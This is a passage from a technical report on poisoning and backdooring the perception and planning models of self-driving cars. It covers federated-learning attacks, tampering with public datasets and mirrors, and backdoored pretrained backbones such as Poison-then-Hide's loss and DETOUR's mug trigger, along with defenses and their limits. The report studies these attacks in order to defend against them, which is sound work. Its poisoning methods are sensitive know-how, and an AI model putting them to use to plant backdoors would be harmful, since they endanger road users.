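Krum made the attack twice as effective, probably because the malicious updates resembled one another more than the honest ones did. The malicious vehicles all taught the model the same mistake, while the honest vehicles had seen different mixtures of roads. Krum selects the update with the closest neighbors, so it would often have picked a malicious one. The variety of roads also helped the attack under plain averaging. When Liu and Papadimitratos gave every vehicle the same mixture, the model classified only 18.5% of the "water" images as "dry".

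*FedTrident* uses the similarity of malicious updates to detect them. The last layer of a classifier has one output neuron for each class. In every round, the server finds the two neurons whose weight changes are largest and vary most between vehicles, which should be the neurons for "water" and "dry". It sorts the vehicles into two groups by their changes to those weights and discards the group whose changes are more alike.

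The server also keeps a rating for each vehicle. It starts at 0.80 and rises by 0.05 when an update looks good. The first bad update lowers it by 0.15, a second in a row by 0.30 and a third by 0.45, so three in a row are enough to exclude a vehicle. The server then subtracts that vehicle's earlier accepted contributions from the shared model. For a different network, discarding suspicious updates left 14.0% of "water" images classified as "dry". Excluding the vehicles reduced this to 3.8%, and subtracting their past contributions reduced it to 1.7%.

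To exclude a vehicle, the server has to recognize it from one round to the next. Liu and Papadimitratos propose pseudonymous certificates, which link a vehicle's updates within one training run but not across runs.

It is unclear whether this defense would stop a backdoor. The malicious vehicles relabeled every "water" image they had, which strongly affects two neurons, while a backdoor with a rare trigger changes the answers for far fewer images. Garg and colleagues' path predictor does not have an output neuron for each class. The method as described always sorts the vehicles into two groups, so it would discard some honest ones in a round without attackers. *FedTrident* recognized "water" more often than the unattacked model but had slightly lower overall accuracy (84.8% against 86.1%), so it may push the model toward answering "water".

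### Safety messages between vehicles

Connected vehicles broadcast short safety messages with their position, speed and acceleration. In two studies of vehicle networks, the model takes up to 22 numbers describing a message and classifies it as genuine or part of an attack on the network. This task is different from interpreting camera images, so the results are of little use for judging camera systems.

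Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, used such a model to measure how much averaging dilutes a backdoor. Each of 94 simulated vehicles averaged its weights with its neighbors' weights, without a server. The trigger was a reported position of (0, 0). When a vehicle learned alone, adding the trigger to 10% of its data and falsifying the labels made the model accept 94% of triggered attack messages. When the vehicles shared their weights, poisoning ten of them resulted in an acceptance rate just over 20%, and the attacker had to poison about 70 to reach 90%.

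*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) uses the same simulated messages to test a version of the attack that keeps the labels correct. The attacker takes 10% of a vehicle's genuine messages and replaces their most informative numbers with extreme values typical of malicious messages. The altered messages are still labeled "genuine", so the model learns to accept messages with those values. The attack succeeded more often as more vehicles were compromised, and accuracy on unaltered messages hardly changed.

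The defense runs on each vehicle before training. It looks for messages labeled "genuine" that resemble malicious ones, then relabels or deletes them. This kept the attack's success low. An attacker who controls the vehicle's software could turn the defense off, so it protects only against someone who can tamper with the data but not the software.

Sagduyu and colleagues then treat the situation as a game. Let $r_A$ be the probability that the attack succeeds without the defense and $r_D$ the probability with it. Attacking costs $c_A$ and defending costs $c_D$, in the same units. If $c_A$ is greater than $r_A$, the attacker stays away. If it is less than $r_D$, attacking pays even against a defended network. In between, provided the defense costs less than the reduction in risk it buys, each side does best by being unpredictable:

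$$p_{attack} = \frac{c_D}{r_A - r_D}, \qquad p_{defend} = \frac{r_A - c_A}{r_A - r_D}$$

With invented values of $r_A = 0.8$, $r_D = 0.2$, $c_A = 0.5$ and $c_D = 0.15$, the attacker attacks a quarter of the time and the defender defends half the time. In this range, lowering the defense cost $c_D$ leads to fewer attacks. The model assumes that both sides value a successful attack equally, which is doubtful when an attack could cause a crash. But its outcome does depend on the cost of compromising vehicles, which most experiments ignore.

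### How many vehicles could an attacker control?

Garg and colleagues assumed the attacker controls 10% of the vehicles, and Liu and Papadimitratos assumed 30%. In a fleet of a million, that would be 100,000 and 300,000 cars. Shejwalkar and colleagues criticize the field for assumptions like these. Earlier studies of attacks that degrade a model typically let the attacker control 20% to 50% of the devices. For Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones.

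They argue that an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of devices to poison data, or 0.01% to forge updates. The attacker would have to buy and modify devices or take over an existing network of hacked ones, avoid detection, and keep up with every change to the training software. Anyone who could control a tenth of the devices, such as an insider at the company, could probably control the server too.

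With those limits, plain averaging resisted poisoning fairly well. On a handwriting dataset, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% under data poisoning and to 73.4% under forged updates. When the server used a robust rule, accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point, even with 1% of devices malicious. Norm bounding worked about as well as more complicated methods, and limiting how much data each device could contribute stopped most data poisoning.

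These experiments measured attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. A backdoor is supposed to leave accuracy alone, so the results don't prove that a small share of vehicles couldn't plant one. A rough calculation suggests that it would at least be difficult. If $m$ of $N$ vehicles are malicious and each poisoned update moves the model by $\Delta$ before averaging, the expected total push over $R$ rounds is

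$$R \times \frac{m}{N} \times \Delta$$

The number of vehicles per round cancels out, so the attacker's total contribution is the number of rounds multiplied by its share of the vehicles. In Garg and colleagues' experiment this is 30 × 0.1, or three full updates. With 0.1% of vehicles it would be 0.03, and the attacker would need 3,000 rounds to reach three. The attacker's share of the fleet therefore matters in federated learning, whereas the number of poisoned examples may matter more in central training. The calculation ignores any fading of the poison's effect between poisoned updates. It also assumes that the attacker can't enlarge those updates, so a limit on their size is worth having.

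An attacker would pay far more for cars than for phones, which Shejwalkar and colleagues price at about $25 each for such a network. But cars of one model run nearly identical software, so a single remotely exploitable flaw could expose a large part of a fleet at once. The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% come from experience with phones, and there is no comparable estimate for vehicles.

### Does any carmaker train this way?

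No carmaker appears to have confirmed that it uses federated learning on customers' cars to train driving perception. Garg and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Toyota and Ford were exploring it for tasks such as object detection and predicting turn signals. Other projects are trials, often for tasks other than driving perception. The automotive industry consortium AECC tested federated learning for estimating the remaining range of electric cars (*Distributed Battery Electric Vehicle (BEV) Range Estimation via Personalized Federated Learning*, 2024). In July 2026, the European research program SNS JU was still presenting federated learning in connected vehicles as a proof of concept (*Proof of concept (PoC) of use of federated learning in connected vehicles*, 2026). A publicly funded project at the research center AI Sweden runs until June 2027.

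Solooki, in *From Pilot to Production*, says that most federated learning efforts in transportation remain pilots and rarely reach production across a fleet. Solooki works for a company that sells federated learning systems and has reason to stress the difficulties, but the public record supports the claim. The only contrary claim is in Metavert's *Data Privacy in Automotive AI*, which states without citing a source that BMW refines its lane-departure and pedestrian-detection models with updates computed in the car. No BMW statement seems to support this.

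Federated training of driving models is in production between data centers rather than vehicles. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training*, published in October 2024, describes a system that had run for more than a year and produced about a dozen models, including ones that detect traffic lights and signs and find the car's path. The system uses two data centers in different countries because privacy laws restrict moving the recordings across borders. A talk summary from NVIDIA (2024) names the countries as China and the United States.

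The server passes the model back and forth between the two data centers and takes an update from one at a time, so averaging doesn't dilute a poisoned update. Krum and trimmed mean would be useless because they need an honest majority, which two participants can't provide if one is compromised, but the server could still test each new version on clean data. Both data centers are professionally run and hold complete recordings that staff can inspect. Hacking a customer's car would give an attacker no direct access to this system. The attacker would have to get poisoned frames or labels into one of the two collections, using the same routes as for any central dataset.

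## Public driving datasets

Most of the attacks described so far used public data, because researchers rarely have access to a carmaker's recordings. An attacker could also poison a public dataset without breaking into a carmaker's systems, since anyone can download the data and many people pass on copies. It is less clear how the poison would then get into a car.

### What the datasets contain and who hosts them

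Researchers recorded KITTI from a station wagon around Karlsruhe, Germany, and released it in 2012. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes KITTI as the first large driving dataset with several kinds of sensors and 3D labels. nuTonomy, a robotaxi company now called Motional, recorded nuScenes by driving two small electric cars around Boston and Singapore. Researchers at Berkeley released BDD100K with help from the dashcam company Nexar, according to Robohub's *BDD100K*. In October 2025, NVIDIA published a much larger collection recorded in 25 countries.

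The KITTI counts in the table come from Voxel51's *KITTI* guide, the BDD100K figures from another Voxel51 guide, and the nuScenes counts from Scale AI's *nuScenes by Aptiv ImageNet for Autonomous Vehicles*. A checksum is a short string computed from a file that changes if someone alters the file.

| Dataset | Size | Labels | Host | License | Checksums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 7,481 training and 7,518 test images for object detection | 2D and 3D boxes, with some corrections by crowd workers | The maintainers' server; also listed in Amazon's open-data registry | Non-commercial | None on the homepage |
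| nuScenes | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, with 40,000 labeled frames | 1.4 million 3D boxes in 23 classes, by Scale AI | Public Amazon storage managed by Motional | Free for academic use; commercial licenses for sale | None in Amazon's registry |
| Waymo Open | 798 training recordings of about 20 seconds in the set that Qi and colleagues used; 4,021 segments in *WOD-E2E* | 3D boxes; driven paths and raters' preferences | Waymo, after registration | Non-commercial, with a ban on use in vehicles | None on the public license page |
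| BDD100K | 100,000 videos of 40 seconds | One labeled frame per video | Berkeley, after registration | Free for education, research and not-for-profit use | An MD5 checksum for the video archive, passed on by a mirror |
| NVIDIA's dataset | 310,895 clips of 20 seconds | Made by software | Hugging Face, after accepting the license | Development of autonomous vehicles with NVIDIA technology, including commercial | SHA-256 checksums that Hugging Face computes for large files |

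Waymo and Berkeley may show checksums to registered users. Some maintainers publish them openly, as E and Breckon (2024) did for a driving dataset from Durham University in *MD5 file checksums for Dur360BEV research data collection*.

Other recent releases are more specialized. In September 2026, Motional (2026) released nuReasoning, which has 20,000 unusual driving situations and 247,000 annotations about what the car did and why. People had already downloaded a small preview more than 50,000 times. NVIDIA's *CASCADE* adds annotations about cause and effect to more than 2,000 existing NVIDIA clips.

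### Altering the original release

People at the annotation firm have the best opportunity to poison a dataset before it is published. Scale AI put the nuScenes labels through several rounds of quality control but did not document them. Fong and colleagues report that their team then checked the size and class of every tracked object and the position and orientation of every box. The team also found several missing annotations by watching videos of each scene with the boxes drawn in. A wrong class or a deleted box would therefore have reached the published dataset only if both companies had missed it.

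The team could afford this because nuScenes contains only about five and a half hours of driving. NVIDIA's dataset is about 310 times as long, and software generates its labels. A fault in the labeling model could cause the same error in many clips, and checking every box by hand would be far more expensive.

An attacker needs control of the server or the publisher's account to poison a dataset after publication. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterward would receive the poisoned data, including university researchers and any companies with a commercial license. Copies downloaded before the attack would stay clean, though, and someone could compare them with the new version. The *nuScenes* entry in the Registry of Open Data on AWS marks the dataset as finalized, so an unexplained difference would be suspicious.

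Two developers could hold different but genuine copies of the same dataset, because maintainers sometimes revise their data. KITTI's maintainers have fixed errors in road labels, refined depth measurements and replaced a set of vehicle positions. NVIDIA's original page for its driving dataset lists 310,895 clips, but NVIDIA's *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore*, a converted subset from March 2026, gives the size of the full dataset as 306,152 clips. NVIDIA may have removed the other 4,743, since it reserves the right to update the dataset and ask users to delete old versions.

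On September 7, 2026, KITTI's maintainers had to restore their servers to a backup from August 7, and researchers who had submitted results in between had to submit them again. The maintainers did not give a cause, and nothing suggests that anyone altered the data. But the homepage has no checksum that someone who downloaded KITTI during that month could use to verify their copy.

### Altering a mirror or a converted copy

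Anyone with an account on a site such as Hugging Face can upload a dataset, so an attacker could easily publish an altered copy there. One unofficial copy on Hugging Face, *BDD100K Images*, which someone uploaded for a separate research project, had 12,084 downloads in one month. Another, *BDD100K videos*, had 6,171. Its uploader split the original archive into 19 parts without recompressing it and provided checksums for the parts and the whole. A dishonest uploader could provide matching checksums for altered files, so users need to get the checksum from the original publisher.

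Converted copies are harder to check because their files are supposed to differ from the originals. One set of 10,000 BDD100K images on Hugging Face comes with instructions for loading the data from another user's account, so it is apparently a copy of a copy. *Gen-nuScenes*, also on Hugging Face, is a 24-gigabyte generated version of the nuScenes training data. The site displays a checksum for it, but a matching checksum proves only that the user received the file the uploader posted. To verify a converted copy fully, a user would have to repeat the conversion from the original files.

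Many users would never look for tampering. UOIT's *Getting the KITTI data*, a university course guide, tells students that an error while unpacking the archive means the file is corrupt. This test catches an interrupted download, but an archive that an attacker had repacked with false labels would open without error.

Students and researchers who choose a download for convenience are the most likely to train on such copies. Companies also sometimes get datasets through intermediaries. For example, Applied Intuition has offered nuScenes in its commercial data-search tool, which lets engineers export clips to train their detectors. There is no sign of tampering in any of these copies.

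### Why web datasets are more exposed

Publishers of large web image collections often distribute a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. This creates a weakness that these driving datasets mostly avoid. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes two ways to exploit changes in web content.

In a split-view attack, the attacker buys an expired domain that appears in a dataset's list of image addresses and puts different images at those addresses. The publisher saw harmless images when compiling the list, but later users download the attacker's. In a frontrunning attack, the attacker edits a crowdsourced site such as Wikipedia shortly before someone takes a snapshot of it for training. The snapshot keeps the edit even if a volunteer reverses it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could poison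 a substantial part of real datasets at a reasonable cost, and proposed inexpensive defenses.

Motional distributes the nuScenes recordings rather than links to them, so an attacker could not change the dataset by buying an expired domain. The attacker would have to persuade people to use an altered mirror. Web poisoning could still reach a car indirectly, through a backbone or a vision-language model trained on web images.

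### Contributing to a dataset

None of the datasets in the table invites the public to add recordings, but the driving dataset comma10k invites people to label images. The open-source project tracker ecosyste.ms describes it as 10,000 crowdsourced images and dates it to February 2020. Volunteers color each pixel to mark it as road, lane markings, something movable, the car itself or an area where the car can't drive. They submit their work through GitHub, where maintainers can compare it with the previous version before accepting it. New volunteers start with one image so they can get feedback.

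A malicious volunteer would control labels but not images, like a worker at an annotation firm. Someone who labeled 100 images would control 1% of the dataset's labels. GitHub records each accepted change and the account that submitted it, so maintainers who found one false label could check that account's other changes. If they accepted a false label and removed it a week later, copies made during that week would still contain it, as in a frontrunning attack.

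The project belongs to the maker of openpilot, a driver-assistance system, so its labels could affect real cars. In 2020, openpilot's driving models learned mostly from the paths that people drove. A separate network, trained on labels like these, helped prepare the data by filtering out moving objects and the car's own interior. The developers also planned to train a network on the first 1,000 labeled images and have it draft labels for the next 1,000, so a consistent error in the first batch could have spread to the second. The dataset's license permits commercial use, so others can train on it too.

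Robotics projects accept more from strangers than driving datasets do. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, July 2026) examines the risk of poisoning on LeRobot, a platform where people share recordings of robots performing tasks. A contributor can supply the camera images, the written command and the robot's movements, and so has full control of both images and labels.

Bühler and Schutera recorded a robot arm placing a Lego brick on a black square. They made poisoned recordings, called episodes, by adding the nonsense trigger word "!Imperio" to the command, repeating the first camera frame throughout and replacing every movement with one fixed position. Then they fine-tuned a small model on 320 clean episodes plus zero, one or three poisoned ones. They tested each version in 90 trials with the trigger word and 30 without it.

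| Poisoned episodes | Success without the trigger word | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned episodes, the arm moved to the fixed position and stayed there. With one, it still moved roughly as it should but rarely finished the task. The strange word nearly halved success even without poisoning (first row), so the backdoor didn't cause the entire drop.

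Three episodes also contain many training examples. The LeRobot community collection had 22,900 episodes and 10.6 million frames, or about 460 frames per episode. At that length, three episodes would contain about 1,400 frames, although the three episodes here showed only three different images.

Bühler and Schutera estimate that poisoning 1% of the community collection would take about 230 episodes, though they acknowledge that nobody has tested the attack at that scale. Their estimate assumes that success depends on the fraction of episodes poisoned. If it depends on the number instead, as experiments on language models suggest, far fewer might be enough. A shared repository of driving logs would give contributors similar control, but the trigger would have to be something the car could see, unless the model trained on the logs also took written or spoken commands.

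### Publishing corrected labels

An attacker can also publish new labels for recordings that people already have. Researchers have reason to want corrected labels, since KITTI's contain many errors. If most of the corrections were real, researchers might adopt the new labels because they improved their detectors. Users are already used to separate label files, and *CASCADE* is a legitimate example of one organization adding annotations to existing recordings.

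This attacker controls only the labels, as a worker at an annotation firm does, and so has to rely on a trigger that already appears in the images, such as the one in the umbrella attack. KITTI is so small that such a trigger may not appear often enough for the attack to work.

A user can compare the new labels with the old ones and inspect only the changes, but for KITTI this could still be a lot of work. In the manual recheck of 97 images mentioned earlier, people added, removed or adjusted 965 boxes. At the same rate, correcting all 7,481 training images would involve about 74,000 changes. If 300 of those (0.4%) were malicious, a random check of 500 changes would miss them all about 13% of the time. A reviewer could do better by looking first at deleted pedestrians and changed classes, because most honest corrections in the recheck adjusted boxes or added missing cars.

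### Poison that survived data augmentation

Developers who find a public dataset too small often enlarge it with generated examples. In July 2026, Lazrag and colleagues tested this on 3D point clouds and found that it strengthened the poison. Some earlier studies had suggested that it weakens poison, because a generator mainly reproduces features that most of its training examples share.

The researchers used two classes from ModelNet, a collection of computer-designed 3D objects. The training set had 1,500 objects from each class and the test set had 300. They poisoned up to 40% of the objects in the target class by deleting a random half of each one's points and leaving its label unchanged.

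In one version of the experiment, the researchers trained a classifier directly on these objects. In the other, they first trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on the poisoned class. A GAN consists of one network that generates examples and another trained to distinguish them from real ones. The researchers then trained the classifier on the generated objects and unaltered objects from the other class. Both versions used the same number of training examples and an image-recognition design called InceptionNet, adapted to two classes. The researchers ran each version five times.

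Lazrag and colleagues define attack success as the number of additional target objects the classifier misses, divided by the number of all tested objects. Half of the test set belongs to the other class, so this figure understates the effect on the target class. The last two columns of the table show the additional misses as a share of the 300 target objects.

| Poisoned share of the target class | Attack success, original objects | Attack success, generated objects | Extra targets missed, original | Extra targets missed, generated |
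|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% | 2% | 13% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12.0% | 6% | 24% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% | 12% | 35% |

The other scores are consistent with this conversion. At a 40% poisoning rate, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, was 0.93 with original objects and 0.79 with generated ones. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing, was 0.88 and 0.70, respectively.

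The damage therefore passed through the generator and grew. Lazrag and colleagues suggest that the GAN strengthened features found in both clean and poisoned objects. They did not count the defective generated objects, so the results don't establish that the number of poisoned examples increased. The attack made the classifier worse at recognizing ordinary objects without using a trigger, which makes it availability poisoning. Checking accuracy by class would reveal it.

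A driving detector has a much harder task than this classifier. It must find and draw boxes around the cars and pedestrians in a scan of an entire street, whereas each ModelNet sample is a single complete object. Missing points are also normal in road scans, because lidar captures only the near side of a car, and a car twice as far away returns roughly a quarter as many points. Real scans therefore contain many sparse objects, so deleting half the points might do less damage to a detector trained on them.

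Lazrag and colleagues also estimate that poisoning at the 40% rate has a 4% probability of affecting a vehicle's decision-making for original objects and a 13% probability for generated ones. They obtained these figures by feeding the attack's success rate into a diagram of a vehicle's systems, with some connections set by expert judgment and others based on nuScenes. They did not test a vehicle or driving model, so the 13% is not a crash risk or a measured rate of bad decisions.

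### From a research dataset to a production car

A company that follows the licenses of most public driving datasets cannot train its production vehicles on them, so poisoned data in those datasets would not reach the vehicles directly. KITTI's maintainers forbid commercial use. Waymo (2025) forbids anyone to use its dataset, or a model trained on it, to operate a vehicle or help operate one. Under Torc's *Commercial Use Policy*, unlicensed commercial use of the company's TruckDrive dataset is a material breach.

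License terms can get lost when people copy a dataset. One copy of BDD100K on Hugging Face is tagged "bsd", after a permissive software license, although the same page quotes Berkeley's terms for education, research and not-for-profit use. A small sample of Waymo's motion data on Hugging Face has a general non-commercial license instead of Waymo's own. NVIDIA is also inconsistent on its own pages. It calls the license for *CASCADE* non-commercial but allows commercial use of the main dataset under a license with the same name. An engineer who relied on a tag could use restricted data without realizing it.

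Motional sells commercial licenses for nuScenes, and NVIDIA lets companies use its dataset to develop vehicles with NVIDIA technology. NVIDIA's announcement of the wider collection suggested using the data for pretraining, testing and fine-tuning before deployment. NVIDIA's dataset therefore has the most direct legal path to a production car. Since NVIDIA forbids redistribution, a company that follows the license would download the dataset from NVIDIA, and an attacker targeting that company through the dataset would have to compromise the original release.

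A carmaker with a large fleet has little reason to add public frames to its own, especially if they come from different cameras and lidars. A startup with little data of its own is more likely to do so. Even a large fleet's data might not dilute the poison enough to stop an attack. Suppose a carmaker added the 40,000 labeled nuScenes frames to 50 million of its own, and 300 of the public frames were poisoned. Only 0.0006% of the combined frames would be poisoned, but 300 could be enough if the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned frames rather than their share.

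Poisoned public frames could affect a model indirectly, without being in its final training set. For example, a team may pretrain a backbone on public data and then train it further on its own recordings. A backdoor planted during pretraining would have to survive the later training.

An attacker could also poison training through shared code. Researchers usually load nuScenes with software that matches the labeled boxes to the camera images. If an attacker altered a popular version of that software to shift or delete boxes during loading, the network would train on false labels even though the data files still matched their checksums. If a company used the same code to load its own recordings, the change could falsify those labels too. Copying only a network's design from a research paper and training it from scratch does not transfer any poisoning from the benchmark.

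Public data can also affect other datasets through the models used to process or label them. To protect privacy, Motional blurred faces and license plates in nuScenes with a detector that it had trained on public datasets. Poison in those datasets could have made the detector blur the wrong part of an image, but it could not have changed the nuScenes bounding boxes. NVIDIA's *PAIDF Auto Labeling* uses a detector and a vision-language model to generate the training labels themselves from raw video. NVIDIA built it for its Metropolis video product rather than for cars, but a carmaker could use a similar process.

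If poisoned public data gave such a labeling model a backdoor, the backdoor would cause false labels only if the trigger appeared in the carmaker's footage. The carmaker would be training only on its own recordings, so a search of its training set for public images would find none.

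## Pretrained backbones and open driving models

A team that excludes all public frames from its training set can still start from weights that an outsider trained on data the team has never seen.

### How a driving team reuses a model

Training an image network from scratch takes a lot of data and computing time, so teams usually download one. For a detector, engineers might take ResNet-50, a network trained to classify the everyday photographs in a collection called ImageNet, and remove its last layer, which names the class. The rest is the backbone. They attach a detection head, a smaller network that draws and names boxes, and train the combination on their own labeled road scenes. If $f_\theta$ is the backbone and $g_\phi$ the head, the detector computes

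$$\hat{y} = g_\phi(f_\theta(x))$$

Engineers who freeze the backbone train only the head's weights, $\phi$. In full fine-tuning, they also train the backbone's weights, $\theta$. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which takes less compute than full fine-tuning, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

Some teams reuse more than a backbone. VaViM, for example, is an open world model for driving, and its companion VaVAM turns VaViM's internal features into a driving path. Vision-language models for driving often contain CLIP, an image encoder, or backbone, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web.

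### What the trainer controls

An attacker who trains the backbone has more control than a labeling vendor, who has to get poisoned frames into someone else's training run and hope that enough of them survive review. The carmaker receives only the backbone's weights, so its reviewers never see a poisoned frame. The attacker can falsify any label, poison half the dataset, decide when triggered images appear during training, and change the loss, as *BadDet+* does to suppress an object's true class. The attacker can also test the backdoor before release and retrain if it is weak.

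The attacker in *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) uses most of these freedoms. The goal is an encoder that seems normal at release and develops its backdoor only when a customer fine-tunes it on clean data.

The attacker first guesses the customer's task and collects a small dataset for it. Fine-tuning several copies of the encoder on this data imitates what the customer will do. The attacker then searches for a trigger that has no effect on the original encoder but makes the fine-tuned copies output a chosen class. Next, the attacker trains the encoder with the loss

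$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{1}\mathcal{L}_{clean} + \lambda_{2}\mathcal{L}_{pois} + \lambda_{3}\mathcal{L}_{KD} + \lambda_{4}\mathcal{L}_{SP}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{clean}$ teaches the customer's task and $\mathcal{L}_{pois}$ teaches the backdoor. The other two terms keep the encoder's outputs and weights close to the original's, so that it remains useful for general purposes. Finally, the attacker hides the backdoor by replacing $\mathcal{L}_{pois}$ with the penalty

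$$\max\left(0,\; 2 + z_{adv} - \max_{k \neq adv} z_k\right)$$

where $z_k$ is the score for class $k$ and $adv$ is the attacker's class. The penalty disappears only when another class beats the attacker's by at least 2, so the trigger no longer changes the answer.

On satellite photographs in 45 classes, the trigger worked 0.01% of the time at release and 87% of the time after the customer had fine-tuned every layer of a ResNet-50 on clean images. The low figure at release is weak evidence that the trigger was well hidden, because at that point the model classified only about 2% of ordinary satellite photographs correctly, no better than guessing.

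### From an image classifier to a detector

Ordinary backdoors in a classifier rarely carry over to a detector built on it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, poisoned 10% of ImageNet with a patch like the one in *BadNets* and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. The patch worked on the classifier 99.99% of the time. They then froze the backbone and trained a detector on top, and the patch worked on the detector 0.03% of the time. They argue that the classifier had learned the patch together with its surroundings because it classifies the whole image, while a detector has to recognize something inside a box, where the patch alone had little effect.

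To adapt the poison, they redrew a cartoon character in the texture and colors of bananas, placed it at random sizes and positions on blank white images, and labeled these "banana". With 1,300 such images (0.1% of the training set), the backbone learned to produce similar features for the trigger and for real bananas. The detection head, trained only on clean images, learned to detect bananas from those features, so it drew a "banana" box around the trigger 88% of the time. When they pasted the same trigger onto photographs instead of white images, the rate was only 20%.

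They also tried a driving task, training two camera-based 3D detectors on KITTI with "car" as the false class. With the backdoored backbones, the trigger produced a false car 10% and 12% of the time. With clean backbones, it never did. The backdoored backbones also made both detectors worse at finding real cars. On KITTI's moderate difficulty level, average precision (the standard detection score) fell from 18.2 to 15.2 for one and from 14.0 to 12.0 for the other. A team that compared several backbones before choosing one would probably have rejected these.

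### What clean fine-tuning leaves behind

In the linear classifier discussed earlier, the backdoor was a component $c\,u$ of the weights, in a direction $u$ that clean images never use. Clean training does not remove it. For a clean image $x$, one training step with step size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\,\ell'x$, where $\ell'$ is the slope of the loss. The change along $u$ is therefore

$$-\eta\,\ell'\,(u^\top x) = 0$$

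The backdoor component stays at $c$ however long the team trains. Only weight decay, a routine shrinking of all the weights, would reduce it.

In deep networks, the neurons that respond to a trigger often respond to ordinary objects too, so training on clean data changes them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suspect this overlap in their backbone. When they fine-tuned the last three of its five stages on clean images, the attack's success rate fell from 88% to below 20% within six passes through the data. Jin and colleagues cite a 2019 attack whose success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the victim fine-tuned every layer.

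Their own attack survived, and they attribute this mainly to training the encoder on the customer's task as well as the backdoor. During poisoning, the backdoor already worked more than 90% of the time when accuracy on ordinary images was still near 20%. But encoders that the researchers trained further, to higher ordinary accuracy, tended to keep more of the backdoor after fine-tuning (correlation 0.54). Presumably the backdoor in these encoders relies on features that the customer's task also requires, so fine-tuning preserves them.

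The attacker still has to guess the customer's task fairly closely. An encoder prepared for photographs of house numbers lost its backdoor almost completely when the customer fine-tuned it on handwritten digits. This would matter less for driving, since anyone can guess that a car will need to recognize stop signs and pedestrians. The attack's success also depended on the type of encoder. When the attacker and customer used different satellite datasets, the trigger made the model assign the attacker's class to 87% of images with ResNet-50, 49% with CLIP and 40% with the newer DINOv2. The experiments cover only image classification, and the trigger is a pattern of small changes across the whole image, which an object beside the road could not reproduce.

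Other recent backdoors have also survived fine-tuning on clean data. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) reports an average attack success rate of 94% after fine-tuning a backdoored CLIP encoder for three passes over 30,000 clean photographs. In *BadDet+*, most attacks that made traffic signs disappear still succeeded more than 40% of the time after the researchers fine-tuned the detectors on 50 or 100 clean images. A carmaker would use far more data, and nobody seems to have published a test at that scale.

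### Freezing and distillation

Freezing a backbone protects a backdoor in it from later training. *BadDreamer* fine-tuned the released VaViM world model on nuScenes clips, 5% of them poisoned. Each poisoned clip showed the delivery rider in the four frames the model received but not in the four it had to predict. *BadDreamer* then froze the world model and trained VaVAM's path-planning module on clean recordings only.

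With the rider in view, the world model predicted an empty road in 92.5% of test clips, and the planning module failed to yield in 90.3%. Both failures happened together in 86.2% of clips, compared with 12.5% for a world model fine-tuned on clean data. Halving the share of poisoned data reduced the joint failure rate to 70%. The planning module's own training data was clean, so auditing it would not have revealed the attack.

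These tests were open-loop, meaning the researchers scored predicted paths on recorded scenes. In closed-loop driving, the model's decisions move the car and change its next sensor readings, so a car that failed to respond to the rider at first might still brake as it got closer. The collision illustrated in the paper is therefore inferred from the predicted path.

Distillation trains one network to reproduce another's outputs or features. A defender can use it to clean a suspect encoder by training that encoder to imitate a trusted one. Jin and colleagues tried this on their hidden encoders, and the attack's success rate after cleaning was 0.3%. When they fine-tuned the cleaned encoders on harmless images, the rate rose to 20%. When the encoders were trained to imitate a pruned encoder instead, fine-tuning raised the rate from 3.8% to 47%, although the results varied widely between runs.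 A team that already has a trusted encoder could build on that one instead of cleaning a suspect one.

Waymo's small student models learn from large teachers in the same way. Jin and colleagues leave open whether their backdoor would pass from teacher to student. As with a backdoored labeling model, that probably depends on whether the trigger appears in the footage, although a student that starts from the same poisoned backbone may acquire the backdoor even without the trigger.

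### A mug that works anywhere in the picture

A backdoor trained on one fixed patch works poorly when the trigger's size, angle and position change, as they do with a real trigger. *DETOUR* (April 2026) tests a BadNets-style patch on DETR, a detector that uses a transformer to relate all parts of an image to one another. Averaged over six attack goals, the patch succeeded 94% of the time in the top left corner, where it had been during training. Over a grid of positions across the whole image, its average success rate was 21%.

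The paper's own attack uses a coffee mug photographed from many angles. For each poisoned image, the software picks one of the views, resizes it at random and pastes it at a random position, so only the mug stays constant. This raised the average across all positions to 91%, with 94% in the top left corner. With a mug 70 pixels wide instead of 50, the average was 87%.

Accuracy on clean images usually fell by about two points or less from a baseline of 72.2. The exception was the attack that made the detector report nonexistent objects of arbitrary classes, which lowered accuracy by almost eight points.

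The attacker is a model provider who controls the architecture, the weights and the entire training process, then publishes the detector for others to use. The attacker can therefore poison 30% of images in misclassification attacks and 70% in attacks that make objects disappear, which is more than any labeling vendor could expect to get past a customer. The main experiments test the detector as released, without any fine-tuning by the customer.

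The researchers pasted the mug into COCO's everyday photographs with software and used no driving footage, although the paper calls the attack practical. The trigger's size would be a problem on the road. A trigger 50 pixels wide takes up about 8% of the width of a 640-pixel-wide image. To fill that much of the view of a camera that sees 60 degrees across, an object 20 meters away would have to be about 1.8 meters wide, roughly the width of a car, and a real mug would have to be about a meter away. The researchers also avoided very small triggers during training because these tend to vanish as the network shrinks the image. The method may still work with a large object such as a billboard, since it doesn't require the trigger to be a mug.

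### Driving models that answer questions

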